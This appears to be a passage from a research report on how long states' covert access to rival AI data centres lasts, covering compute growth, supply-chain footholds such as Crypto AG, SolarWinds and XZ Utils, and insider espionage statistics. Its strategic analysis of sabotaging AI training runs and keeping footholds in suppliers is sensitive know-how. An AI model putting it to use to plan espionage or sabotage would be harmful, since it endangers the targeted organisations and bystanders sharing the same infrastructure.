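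The world's total AI computing power is growing about as fast as the largest site. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the total has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s in 2026, whereas all chip makers together had sold the equivalent of about 20 million by the end of 2025. Even if no chips were scrapped, those sold before 2026 would make up less than half of the total computing power by the end of the year.

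At this pace, the share of a rival's computing power that a state can reach shrinks far more because the rival adds new machines than because it scraps old ones. If a hypothetical company starts with 100 units of computing power, all within a state's reach, and grows 3.3 times a year, it has about 3,600 units after three years. The state can reach 2.8 per cent of them if the company has kept every old machine, and 1.4 per cent if it has scrapped half. That difference hardly matters to someone planning sabotage. Scrapping can be decisive for a spy, because a single surviving machine may be enough to read documents, and that access ends when the last one is gone.

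The same growth makes small losses easy to replace. If new machines keep arriving as before, the company replaces a loss of 3 per cent in about nine days. An attacker would have to permanently disable about 82 per cent of the company's machines to keep its capacity below the earlier level for six months, the delay that Delaney treats as the minimum for significant sabotage. This calculation covers only lost capacity. Damage to a model or its training data could cause a longer delay than one would expect from the number of machines affected, and a company may have only one site that can run its largest training job.

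### How much warning a new site gives

Large data centres take long enough to build that a rival usually notices them before they are finished. The sites covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power, though some of those dates were still projections. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates one to two years for a data centre costing about $3 billion, and two to three years for one costing $10 billion to $30 billion.

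The fastest builders beat these estimates. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says the company built the original Colossus in 122 days. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing for its successor to February 2025, the first working cluster to October 2025, and 946 megawatts of power for computing equipment to June 2026, less than 16 months after work began. An existing building on the site helped.

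A state that starts looking for access when construction begins may therefore have about as long as the Dutch officers say most operations take. But much of that time is of limited use, because there is no cluster to study before the roof is finished. Epoch AI assumes that workers then take about 150 days to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network before operation starts. Tools that have to fit the site's own systems can therefore be finished only shortly before training begins. A state can prepare by finding out who will build and run the site, and it may guess at the equipment, but it can't confirm that its access is ready before the machines are switched on.

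### What can carry access to a new site

An intruder's access can carry over to a new data centre because the company opening it usually reuses administrators, software, suppliers and employee accounts from its old one. An implant in an old server stays where it is, but a stolen account may work at the new site on the day it opens, if the company gives the account's owner the same rights there. A compromised supplier or a recruited employee can also provide access to the new site if the company keeps using them there.

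Access to an organisation therefore loses value over time differently from access to a machine. Suppose a stolen administrator's account has only a 20 per cent chance of working at a new site, but would reach all of it. For stopping a training run there, the account is worth more than guaranteed access to an old cluster 3 per cent of the size.

An intruder's access does not carry over to a new site that has separate staff and equipment. The employee whose account it stole has no account there, the old supplier has no contract there, and the software may be different. The intruder would have to start again, knowing less about the people and systems than it did the first time.

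There is little public evidence of how much continuity real sites have. Epoch AI's lists of data centre owners and users show who might share staff and accounts, but not whether they do. According to these lists, OpenAI uses data centres owned by Microsoft, Oracle, SoftBank and the Emirati company G42. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that different developers also build OpenAI's new American sites, and names Related Digital as the developer of a campus in Michigan. Access gained through one owner may be useless at another owner's site, while access through OpenAI's own software or staff could in principle extend to all the sites it uses.

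A site's users can also change while its owner stays the same. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of both Colossus sites, but Anthropic as the user of the first and as one of three users of the second. An intruder who entered the first site in 2024 to follow xAI's training could still have access but no longer find that training there, even if no machines had been replaced.

### American and Chinese infrastructure

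Nearly all of the detailed records describe American sites. In March 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the AI supercomputer performance in Pilz and colleagues' dataset and China had 15 per cent, but they estimate that the dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses a different method and reaches a similar share for China, about an eighth of the world's total. It estimates the computing power available to China at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

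China's known sites are smaller, and the best-documented one grew more slowly at first. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that land clearing at the campus, in Inner Mongolia, began in October 2023 and the first building began operating 20 months later, in June 2025. Colossus 2 had its first cluster after eight months. The Horinger buildings took about two years each on average to go from the start of the shell to nearly full operation. In early November 2026 the campus had 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

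Access has been diluted there despite slow construction. The first building had the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in June 2025. Fourteen months later the campus had 81,000, so an intruder confined to that building would have gone from reaching all of the campus's computing capacity to less than a quarter of it. Epoch AI projects 141,000 by early 2028, which would reduce the share to 13 per cent even with the first building still running. It also projects that the newest building will use Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, while the current buildings use the 910B and 910C, so tools made for the old machines might not work on the new ones.

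China may keep old chips in use for longer because chips are scarcer there. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Some of the machines China adds are also old designs. Observer reports that Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion worth of Hopper products to China in the quarter to October 2026, four years after that generation appeared. Knowledge of how Hopper systems work could therefore still be useful in a Chinese data centre that opens in 2027, when a new American one might contain only Rubin chips.

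Chinese companies get computing power from a mix of sources, which makes covert access harder to keep. ChinaTalk lists domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and foreign machines rented over the internet. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is less stable. A developer's most important work may therefore move between platforms, or even between countries, whenever export rules change or a shipment fails to arrive. Its staff and accounts would be the main things that stay the same. The evidence does not show in which country access would last longer, but it suggests that access to people and accounts would outlast access to machines by an even wider margin in China.

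### Three cases

An upgrade in the same building is the easiest case for an intruder. xAI says that it doubled the original Colossus to 200,000 chips in 92 days. An upgrade that only adds machines leaves existing implants in place, so an intruder with an implant on the first 100,000 chips would still have reached half of the site. One with an administrator's account might have reached all of it. If xAI had replaced the old racks instead, the implant would have been lost, but the account would probably have survived. In either case, the intruder would have had to check whether its payload worked on the new machines, so its present access would have survived better than its ready access.

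A new site under the same administration is a harder case. Implants on the old machines stay behind, and those machines' share of the company's computing power starts to shrink when the new site opens. What access the intruder keeps depends on how the company manages its accounts, which outsiders rarely know. The finance account in the earlier invented case would probably survive the move, but it still wouldn't give access to the training cluster. The company might copy an engineer's permissions to the new site to save time, or use the move to tighten them.

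The hardest case is a secret site that a state builds from scratch, with its own staff and equipment. An intruder's access to the country's known AI companies would not reach the site, and because that access would still work as usual, nothing would warn the intruder of the gap. The intruding state would have to discover the site before it could begin an operation to get in, and that operation might take years.

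Such a site is difficult to build. Epoch AI points out that large data centres are hard to hide because their massive cooling equipment is visible from above. But the 86 sites in its directory by September 2026 accounted for only an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Most of the rest is presumably unlisted rather than secret, but it could include a medium-sized secret site. China's government also has experience of running supercomputing centres. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 14 national centres there in 2023, though these are public institutions.

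A complete break with existing organisations would also be difficult. The known companies employ the people who know how to train the most capable models, and they have the software and most of the chips. A government in a hurry would be tempted to use all three, and any of them could bring the intruder's existing access into the new site. Training new staff and writing new software would reduce that risk, but the site would start later.

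How much a state can rely on its existing access therefore depends on which of the two alarms described at the outset it is preparing for: a rival racing openly or one secretly breaking an agreement. A rival that races openly will probably expand through its known companies, and some access to their staff and accounts may carry over from site to site. A rival that is cheating has good reason to use a site with no links to those companies, and a foreign state might be unable to get into that site even after years of access to them.

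## Footholds in the supply chain

Even a site with entirely new staff needs chips, software and spare parts, and its builders will probably get some of them from existing suppliers. An intruder who controls one of those suppliers may not need to break into each new site, because the access can arrive with the equipment. When the owner scraps a server that holds an implant, a compromised supplier may deliver a new implant in the replacement, and a compromised software maker can include one in any update.

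Access through a supplier also keeps up better as the rival adds computing power. An intruder confined to old machines reaches a shrinking share of the total, but one inside a firm that supplies half of every new cluster still reaches half, as long as the firm keeps its contracts and the intruder keeps control of the firm.

The drawback of hiding a foothold in a supplier's product is that the supplier's other customers receive it too. Any of them may find the foothold and warn the rest.

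### Renewing access for half a century

The Swiss company Crypto AG sold encryption equipment to more than 120 countries, whose governments used it to keep diplomatic and military messages secret. The CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly bought the company in 1970 and rigged its machines so that the NSA could break the codes quickly. Crypto Museum dates the joint ownership from 12 June 1970 and the CIA's sole ownership from 30 June 1994. The CIA sold off the company's assets in 2018, according to officials cited in *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, a Washington Post article carried by the Daily Herald and based on internal CIA and BND histories. The foothold therefore lasted about 48 years.

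No single flaw lasted that long, because over the decades the company moved from metal gears to electronic circuits and then to chips and software, and the agencies had to weaken the new designs too. The NSA designed the inner workings of the first all-electronic model in 1967, under an earlier arrangement with the founder. When the company's engineers kept questioning the algorithms, the agencies recruited a Swedish mathematics professor in 1979 to devise weaknesses that were harder to spot.

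The agencies sometimes failed to renew their access. Mengia Caflisch, an engineer who knew nothing of the arrangement, designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it could not read the messages. Executives noticed only after the factory had built 50 machines with the algorithm, and they sold those to banks to keep them away from governments. Another engineer repaired Syria's machines, and the NSA complained that it could suddenly no longer read Syrian traffic. Each new product gave the agencies a chance to renew their access, but somebody had to do the work each time, inside a company where most employees did not know about the arrangement.

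Crypto's customers grew suspicious mainly because of what the United States appeared to know. After the 1986 bombing of a Berlin disco, President Reagan described messages between Libya and its embassy in such detail that other governments could guess how he had learned of them. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines, and in 1992 it arrested a Crypto salesman. In the publicity that followed, at least half a dozen countries, including Argentina, Italy and Saudi Arabia, cancelled or suspended their contracts, though Iran began buying again almost immediately.

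The histories come from the agencies that ran the operation, so their claims of success call for some caution. But American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry later confirmed part of the story. The inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company, SecurityWeek reports.

Crypto AG is evidence that espionage through a supplier can last for decades, but it is a poor guide to keeping access ready for sabotaging an AI project. In its later years, the operation depended on governments that had not replaced their old machines, whereas AI companies constantly add new ones. The rigged machines also only made messages readable. The agencies still had to intercept those messages, and the machines gave them no way to disrupt a customer's systems.

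### How many customers can expose a supplier

Compromising a software supplier can give an intruder access to far more organisations, and within months. Many American agencies monitored their networks with Orion, a program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. According to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, Russia's foreign intelligence service entered the company's network as early as January 2019. It hid a backdoor, a program that can give an intruder remote access, in a genuine version of Orion. From early 2020 it used the backdoor against government agencies and companies.

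SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers received the compromised update and that the hackers then exploited fewer than 100 of them. Nine of the victims were federal agencies, according to Industrial Cyber's *GAO scrutinizes federal responses to SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange cybersecurity incidents*.

An investigation by one customer, the security company FireEye, ended the campaign. FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds that Orion was compromised, according to GAO. CISA warned federal agencies in December. The Russians had been inside SolarWinds for just under two years and had used the backdoor for about one year.

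The intruders kept some of their access for a time after they lost the supplier. House Oversight Democrats (2022) complained that six months after the discovery, the government was still removing the intruders from agencies' networks and might have missed some. An intruder that enters through a supplier can therefore build separate footholds at the customers it cares about, and these may outlast the original route. But after the discovery, every customer knows it has to look for them.

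The XZ Utils case shows that a supply-chain foothold can take years of work and produce no known benefit. XZ Utils is free data-compression software included in many versions of the Linux operating system. Volunteers maintain it, so the intruder had no company to break into or buy. According to the security company Checkmarx, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for years while unknown accounts pressed its long-time maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and added a backdoor. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name, so calling it a state operation would be a guess.

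Andres Freund, a developer, discovered the XZ backdoor in March 2024 while measuring his system's performance. He noticed that failed logins were using a lot of processor time and traced the cause (Alden, *How the XZ backdoor works*, 2024). The backdoor had reached some test versions of Linux. It was only weeks from entering the main versions of Debian and Red Hat, two of the largest Linux distributions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trusted Contributor Plants Sophisticated Backdoor in Critical Open-Source Library* (2024). According to an early account, *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*, Freund had apparently caught it before anyone could exploit it.

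| Case | Duration | Reach | Means of discovery | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | About 48 years of secret ownership | More than 120 countries as customers | Public statements and an arrest raised suspicion; leaked histories revealed the owners in 2020 | At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended contracts in the 1990s, but the operation continued |
| SolarWinds | Just under two years inside the supplier | Nearly 18,000 customers received the update; the hackers exploited fewer than 100 | One customer investigated its own breach | A government-wide clean-up that took more than six months |
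| XZ Utils | Years of gaining trust, then discovery before wide release | Some test versions of Linux | A developer noticed slow logins by chance | Maintainers removed the code; no known victims |

The more customers a foothold reaches, the more likely it is that one of them will discover it. If each of *n* customers independently has a probability *p* of discovering the foothold in a year, the foothold survives the year with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in 1,000, the chance of survival is 90 per cent with 100 customers, 37 per cent with 1,000, and practically zero with 18,000.

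The Russian backdoor worked for months in a product with thousands of customers, so most of them must have been very unlikely to notice it. This makes sense if the hackers left most of them alone. Suppose that each of 18,000 customers has a one in 100,000 chance of noticing an unused backdoor within a year, and that each customer the hackers exploit has a one in 100 chance of noticing the intrusion. The foothold then has about a 31 per cent chance of lasting the year if they exploit 100 customers, and about 76 per cent if they exploit 10. These odds are invented, but they suggest that a widely installed backdoor can last if the intruder uses it against very few customers.

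But restraint does not protect an intruder from chance discovery. Freund was not investigating a breach when he found the XZ backdoor, and nobody is known to have used it against him. Some customers are also much better than others at finding intruders. FireEye's business was finding them, and the organisations most worth spying on may be among the best defended. An AI laboratory that has begun to take security seriously would be another such customer, and if it found the intruder, the intruder could lose access to all the others.

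Crypto AG survived for so long partly because of how its customers responded to suspicion. Argentina became convinced during the Falklands War that its machines were compromised, but the company sent an expert to reassure the government, and Argentina kept buying. A foreign ministry that suspects its cipher machines also has reasons to keep quiet. Swissinfo points out that even after 2020 the affected governments said little, since commenting would have meant admitting their own negligence. Software customers now have less reason to stay silent, because security companies build their reputations by publishing what they find.

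### What suspicion does to the route

AI chips would be an attractive place for a foothold, since a laboratory can't train a large model without them. On 31 July 2025 China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export limits. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature, according to TRT World (2025).

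An Nvidia spokesperson denied that the company's chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely, CTV News reports. A few days later, David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, also ruled out kill switches and spyware, according to Thubron in *Nvidia says no backdoors, kill switches, or spyware in its chips*.

The allegation remains unproven. The regulator's statement referred to technology that experts had supposedly revealed, but did not describe a backdoor found in H20. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) adds that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty. Nvidia's denial doesn't settle the question either, since a company with a secret arrangement would also deny it. Crypto AG's chief executive went on Swiss television in the 1990s to dispute charges he knew were true.

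In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had added tiny chips to server boards made by Supermicro, an American company, and that Apple and Amazon had bought some of the servers. All three companies denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. The report is therefore not evidence that anyone planted a hardware implant, or of how long one can last.

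The Chinese regulator also mentioned an American proposal, the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress had introduced two months earlier. The bill would require makers of advanced chips to include location-verification technology before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Its aim was to stop smugglers from bringing restricted chips into China. The bill had not passed, but it gave China a public reason to distrust American chips.

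The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism on exported AI chips that tracks either their location or the owner's inventory. By early December 2026 it was close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March (FastDemocracy, *Chip Security Act*). Congressional leaders had since agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*).

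Knowing where a chip is does not let anyone disable it. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* supports the bill of that name and says it explicitly forbids kill switches, but the provision it quotes says only that the act may not be read as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders the chip's function. A company could still add one without breaking that provision. The bill's supporters may see this as a technicality, but a Chinese security official deciding whether to buy the chips has good reason to care about it.

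Nvidia has meanwhile started checking locations without waiting for the law. Its Fleet Intelligence software reports where chips are and how they are running. At launch, the software was optional and could not disable a chip, according to Jacobs in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. In December 2026 Nvidia made it compulsory for specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States, so that American officials can check where the chips are. By then it covered more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The software is very different from a covert foothold because customers know about it and can inspect it, but it makes it easier for a foreign buyer to believe that a covert one exists.

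China has responded to its dependence on American chips by restricting them, step by step:

- In late 2025 the government told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips in new projects. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, according to Thubron, in *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*. The Reuters sources behind the story did not know whether this applied nationwide.
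- In January 2026 it limited imports of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, to special cases such as university research, according to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026).
- In May 2026 it banned imports of some Nvidia chips, as Semafor's *China bans import of some Nvidia chips* reports.

Security fears are only one possible motive for the restrictions. BGR also lists the wish to build up Chinese chipmakers and to gain bargaining power with Washington, which might have led to the same restrictions without any talk of backdoors. Whatever the motive, an intruder who hoped to enter through American chips loses that route when the buyer changes supplier, whether or not the old chips contained a backdoor.

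Crypto AG offers cleaner evidence that suspicion alone can have this effect. The Soviet Union and China never bought its machines, because they suspected, without proof, that the company had ties to the West. The countries that cancelled contracts in the 1990s had no proof either. A state that relies on a supplier therefore depends on what the target believes, which is harder to control than whether an implant stays hidden. The state's own officials may weaken the supplier's position by talking about tracking or by revealing too much of what they know.

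A target that suspects a supplier will stop using its equipment only if it has an acceptable alternative. Iran distrusted its Crypto machines for years but went on using them. Chinese AI companies still want American chips because domestic ones lag behind. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that smuggled Nvidia chips made up 22 per cent of China's AI computing resources in 2026 and remote access to foreign data centres another 24 per cent. These figures are uncertain because smugglers hide their sales.

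American policy is also closing this route. Since 19 November 2026, data centres outside the United States have needed an American licence to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, analysts expect the rules to slow Chinese AI development at first and to make home-grown chips a higher priority. Denying China chips therefore conflicts with any effort to reach Chinese projects through them, because as Huawei's chips replace American ones, American suppliers handle fewer of the chips those projects use.

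Changing chips does not replace every supplier, though. A Chinese data centre that runs on Huawei's chips may still use open-source software written by contributors around the world, and the XZ Utils case showed that a patient stranger can gain control of such a project. Checking who wrote every component of its software is harder for a government than banning a brand of chip, which takes one order.

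### Hitting one project and sparing the rest

Spies can compromise a supplier with many customers and still concentrate on a few targets. The SolarWinds hackers sent their backdoor to nearly 18,000 customers and exploited fewer than 100 of them. They did not need to damage anyone's systems to read the documents they wanted. The other customers still had to investigate whether they were victims, so even espionage through a supplier burdens bystanders.

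Crypto AG chose its targets before delivery. It made at least two versions of its products, secure ones for friendly governments and rigged ones for most others. This worked because the company knew who its customers were, and an embassy's cipher machine usually stayed in the embassy. One risk is that a customer who compares its machine with someone else's may notice the difference.

A chipmaker often doesn't know whose model its chips will train. A chip sold to a company in Malaysia may stay there but run work for a customer in China, or a smuggler may move it to another country. Location checks can detect a smuggled chip, but they can't identify who is renting one that stays in Malaysia. If nearly half of China's AI computing comes through smuggling and remote rental, a supplier that rigged only the chips it sold directly to Chinese companies would miss much of what they use. Rigging all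 the chips it sold in South-East Asia would also affect many organisations with no connection to China.

Even if an attacker finds the right site, sabotage could harm the wrong users. At a shared site such as Colossus 2, a fault in the chips or the cooling could interrupt all three users when the attacker objected to only one project. Some companies train new models and serve existing ones at the same site, so the damage might reach a hospital or a bank that pays for an AI service. To avoid this, an attacker would have to distinguish one training job from everything else that uses the same equipment, and controlling the supplier does not by itself provide the information needed to do so.

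A planted weakness may also expose the attacker's own country. American laboratories use the same Nvidia designs as many foreign ones, so a weakness that an American agency left in those designs would also be present in American laboratories unless Nvidia made a separate export version. Reber argues that backdoors and kill switches would help hackers and hostile states. He has a commercial reason to say so, but the argument is sound for any widely used product because the agency cannot ensure that only it finds the weakness.

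An attacker could more easily confine the effects to the target by using a smaller supplier. A contractor that maintains the cooling at a single site can affect only that site, and it has no other customers who might discover the intruder. But this foothold lacks most of what made suppliers attractive, because the contractor gives access to the project's next site only if it wins that contract too, and a government that builds a secret site may give the work to its own engineers. The best supplier for the attacker would serve every site of one project and no one else, but few suppliers other than the project's own internal departments are likely to fit that description.

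Access to suppliers has a narrower use when the rival's sites are secret. Even a secret site needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electrical equipment, so a supplier's order books may show where unexplained deliveries are going. The state only has to read the supplier's records and doesn't have to alter any product, so the supplier's other customers would find no tampering in what they buy.

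## Insiders as long-term access

A foreign intelligence service can recruit someone who already works at an AI company, or plant someone who applies for a job there. Either can still provide access after the company replaces its machines. An engineer who transfers to a new data centre takes her knowledge with her, and the company gives her an account there.

She also understands what she sees. An implant may copy 10,000 documents, but an analyst abroad then has to guess which of the plans in them are still current. The engineer knows that the large training run has slipped to March and that the one in the calendar is only a test. She may also notice things that nobody wrote down, such as several of the best researchers leaving the office in the same month without saying where they are going. That could be the first warning for a government worried about a secret site, and the rival might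 even assign her to work there.

A person can also walk into a building whose computers have no connection to the outside world. No stolen password does that.

An intruder can keep three implants in one network with little extra effort, but an intelligence service that wants the same redundancy from insiders has to recruit three people. Each of them may change their mind or confess, and each knows something about the service.

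### How an insider's access ends

Most of what the public knows about insiders comes from cases of government spies who were caught. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) examines 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. It was written for PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre.

Some insiders lost their access before anyone suspected them. Brian Orr, a computer engineer, worked for the US Air Force on the network that controls military satellites. His employer withdrew his access in 2011, and he retired, taking technical data with him. He later sold it for $5,000 to an FBI agent posing as a representative of China. Jeffrey Charlton, an engineer at Lockheed, retired in 1989 with a store of classified documents and also ended up offering them to the FBI. Orr's data could have helped someone else disrupt the satellites, but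 neither man could still access the systems himself.

An insider may also stop wanting to help. Among the 67 people in Herbig's study who began after 1989, money was a motive for 28 per cent, divided loyalties for 22 per cent, and disgruntlement for slightly fewer. Sixty-eight per cent received no payment. A grudge against a manager may fade when the manager leaves, and an intelligence service that pays nothing has little to offer an insider who wants to stop.

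Other people can expose an insider who has made no mistake. Hassan Abujihaad, a signalman in the US Navy, came to the authorities' attention after a raid on a jihadist publisher's home in London found a Navy battle group's travel plan. Later a former roommate, under arrest for a different plot, told investigators how Abujihaad had reacted to the publisher's arrest. Abujihaad had left the Navy years before the FBI arrested him.

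Staying in touch with an insider adds to the danger. In the most recent group, in-person meetings made up 57 per cent of the methods of passing information that public records mention. A service has to ask its insider to find out whether they still have the right job and are still willing, much as Volt Typhoon's hackers had to log in again to check their access.

### How long Americans have spied

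Herbig sorts the 209 people by when they began and how long they continued.

| Outcome | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before passing any information | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for less than 1 year | 20% | 13% | 21% |
| Spied for 1 to 4.9 years | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Spied for 5 years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

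When estimating how long insider access lasts, it makes sense to leave out people who never passed anything to a foreign state, because they never gave it working access. That leaves 48 people in the most recent group, of whom about 71 per cent spied for at least a year and 25 per cent for at least five. In the earliest group, 77 per cent spied for at least a year and 40 per cent for at least five. Human sources therefore seem to last far longer than the BRICKSTORM implants, of which only about 1 per cent would last five years.

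The risk also seems to fall with time. If the earliest group had lost 23 per cent of its members every year, only 28 per cent would have lasted five years, but 40 per cent did. As with the well-hidden footholds in the earlier example, those who get through the first year are probably better placed or more careful than the rest.

Herbig calls the decline in long spying careers heartening for counterespionage. Part of the decline may arise because the data stop at the end of 2015. Someone who began spying in 2008 and was still spying in 2017 does not appear in the table, and nobody who began after 2010 had time to reach five years before the cutoff. Investigators had decades to find the long-serving spies of the 1960s. The recent group also includes more leakers, export offenders and others whose offences may have been brief. In that group, 78 per cent committed classic espionage, compared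 with 94 per cent of the earliest group.

Like dwell times, these figures leave out undiscovered cases. Taylor and Snow (2010) acknowledge the same gap in a similar collection of American spies.

Famous cases are a worse guide to how long insiders last. John Walker, a Navy radioman whose arrest in 1985 led to PERSEREC's creation, spied for 20 years. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Worst Cases of Espionage in US History* (2023) includes Robert Hanssen of the FBI, who sold secrets to Moscow from 1979 to 2001, and Larry Wu-tai Chin, who spied for about three decades. People remember these men largely because they had time to do a lot of damage. A planner who took them as typical would expect an insider to last 20 years or more, but only 12 of the 67 people in Herbig's most recent group lasted even five.

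A service also has limited control over where its insiders work. Of the 67 people in the most recent group, 59 per cent volunteered, family or friends recruited some of the others, and foreign intelligence services recruited only 16. A volunteer brings whatever access his job gives him, which may be of little use if he works in accounts, for example.

### One compromise, many losses

A whole network of human sources can collapse quickly, as happened to one the CIA had spent years building in China. The Irish Times' *China stifled US spying by killing at least 12 CIA informants* cites former American officials who said China killed at least a dozen of the agency's sources between the last weeks of 2010 and the end of 2012. Two of the officials put the total killed or imprisoned at 18 to 20.

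The officials disagreed about the cause. Some blamed a traitor inside the CIA, and others thought China had broken into the covert system the agency used to communicate with its sources. DW's *China 'killed CIA sources, crippled spying'* (2017) mentions a third explanation, careless spy work. An FBI investigation that began around 2012 led to the arrest of Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, but a New York Times article reproduced by Small Wars Journal reports that some former officials suspected both a traitor and a hack.

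In 2018, the case for a technical failure became more specific. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* reported that the CIA used a separate, interim system for sources it had not yet fully vetted, so that a bad source could not endanger the others. But an error connected the interim system to the main one. The FBI and the NSA tested the interim system and found that experts with access to it could get into the main system. One discovery could therefore have exposed many people, though other failures may also have exposed them.

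Separate accidents are a poor explanation for losses on this scale. If the network had 20 sources, each with an independent 10 per cent risk of exposure a year, the CIA would have expected to lose about four in two years, and the chance of losing 18 or more would have been practically zero. A traitor at headquarters can expose many sources at once, as can a compromised communications system that they share. Newstalk reports that the losses in China were comparable in number to those in the Soviet Union and Russia after Hanssen and Aldrich Ames betrayed the sources there.

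A service with five insiders in a rival's AI project may be much less protected against losing access than it thinks if the same officer runs all five or they all report through the same system. Insiders are also harder to replace than implants. China reportedly shot one CIA source in front of his colleagues in the courtyard of a government building, and people who heard about it would be more reluctant to work for the CIA.

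### The insider at Natanz

The best-known account of an insider helping with cyber sabotage concerns Stuxnet, the malicious code that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium plant. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. The account has two versions, which differ on who the insider was.

In the first account, Zetter and Modderkolk's *Revealed* (2019), the mole was an Iranian engineer already working for the AIVD, the Dutch intelligence service, when the CIA and Israel's Mossad asked the agency for help in 2004. He got into the Natanz nuclear plant by posing as a mechanic for a front company, and gave the Americans and Israelis information they needed to develop the Stuxnet code. The Jerusalem Post's *Secret Dutch mole aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program* adds that an earlier front company had failed to get him in, and that he later lost physical access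 to the plant.

The second version comes from a two-year investigation that the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant published in January 2024. It names the insider as Erik van Sabben, a Dutchman who worked for a transport company in Dubai. The AIVD recruited him in 2005, according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*. He had technical training, business in Iran and an Iranian wife. One source told the newspaper that the code was on a water pump he installed at Natanz.

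Ralph Langner, who analysed Stuxnet in depth, objects that a water pump cannot carry a copy of it. According to earlier reports, the code arrived on a USB stick. Michael Hayden, who headed the CIA at the time, spoke to the newspaper but would not confirm the pump story because the matter is still classified. NL Times reports that it is also unclear whether Van Sabben, who later died in a motorcycle accident, knew what he was carrying.

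The Dutch government has neither confirmed nor denied the story. In Van Nispen and De Jonge (2024), *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP)*, the interior minister replies to a member of parliament's questions and declines to discuss "alleged involvement" because the law requires secrecy. According to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, parliament's intelligence committee held an extra meeting with ministers about the reports and then saw no reason to ask more. The answers may have satisfied the members, but we can't infer from this what the answers were.

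Huib Modderkolk worked on both accounts, so they are not independent. Both say that the AIVD supplied a man with engineering skills who entered the plant in person, which is plausible. Paganini's *The role of a secret Dutch mole in the US-Israeli Stuxnet attack* reports that Liam O'Murchu, who studied the code at the security company Symantec, also thought the first version of Stuxnet had required someone on the ground. How the code got in remains unproven.

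If the outline is right, it also shows that this kind of access is slow. In the 2019 version, the Dutch already had an insider when the request came, but the sabotage still did not begin until 2007. In the 2024 version, it began about two years after the insider was recruited. Both delays are longer than any warning time Gan calculated for a cheated country.

### Stealing once and sabotaging on call

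No public case shows a state keeping an insider at an AI company in reserve for sabotage. The best-documented theft from an AI company was by Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom Google hired as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he copied confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Prosecutors showed the jury more than 2,000 pages describing Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, a custom networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

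Meanwhile, a start-up in China offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own start-up there, which proposed to build systems for training large models. Prosecutors said that while he was in China promoting it, he had an intern use his Google identity card to make it look as if he was at the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024, almost 22 months after the first upload.

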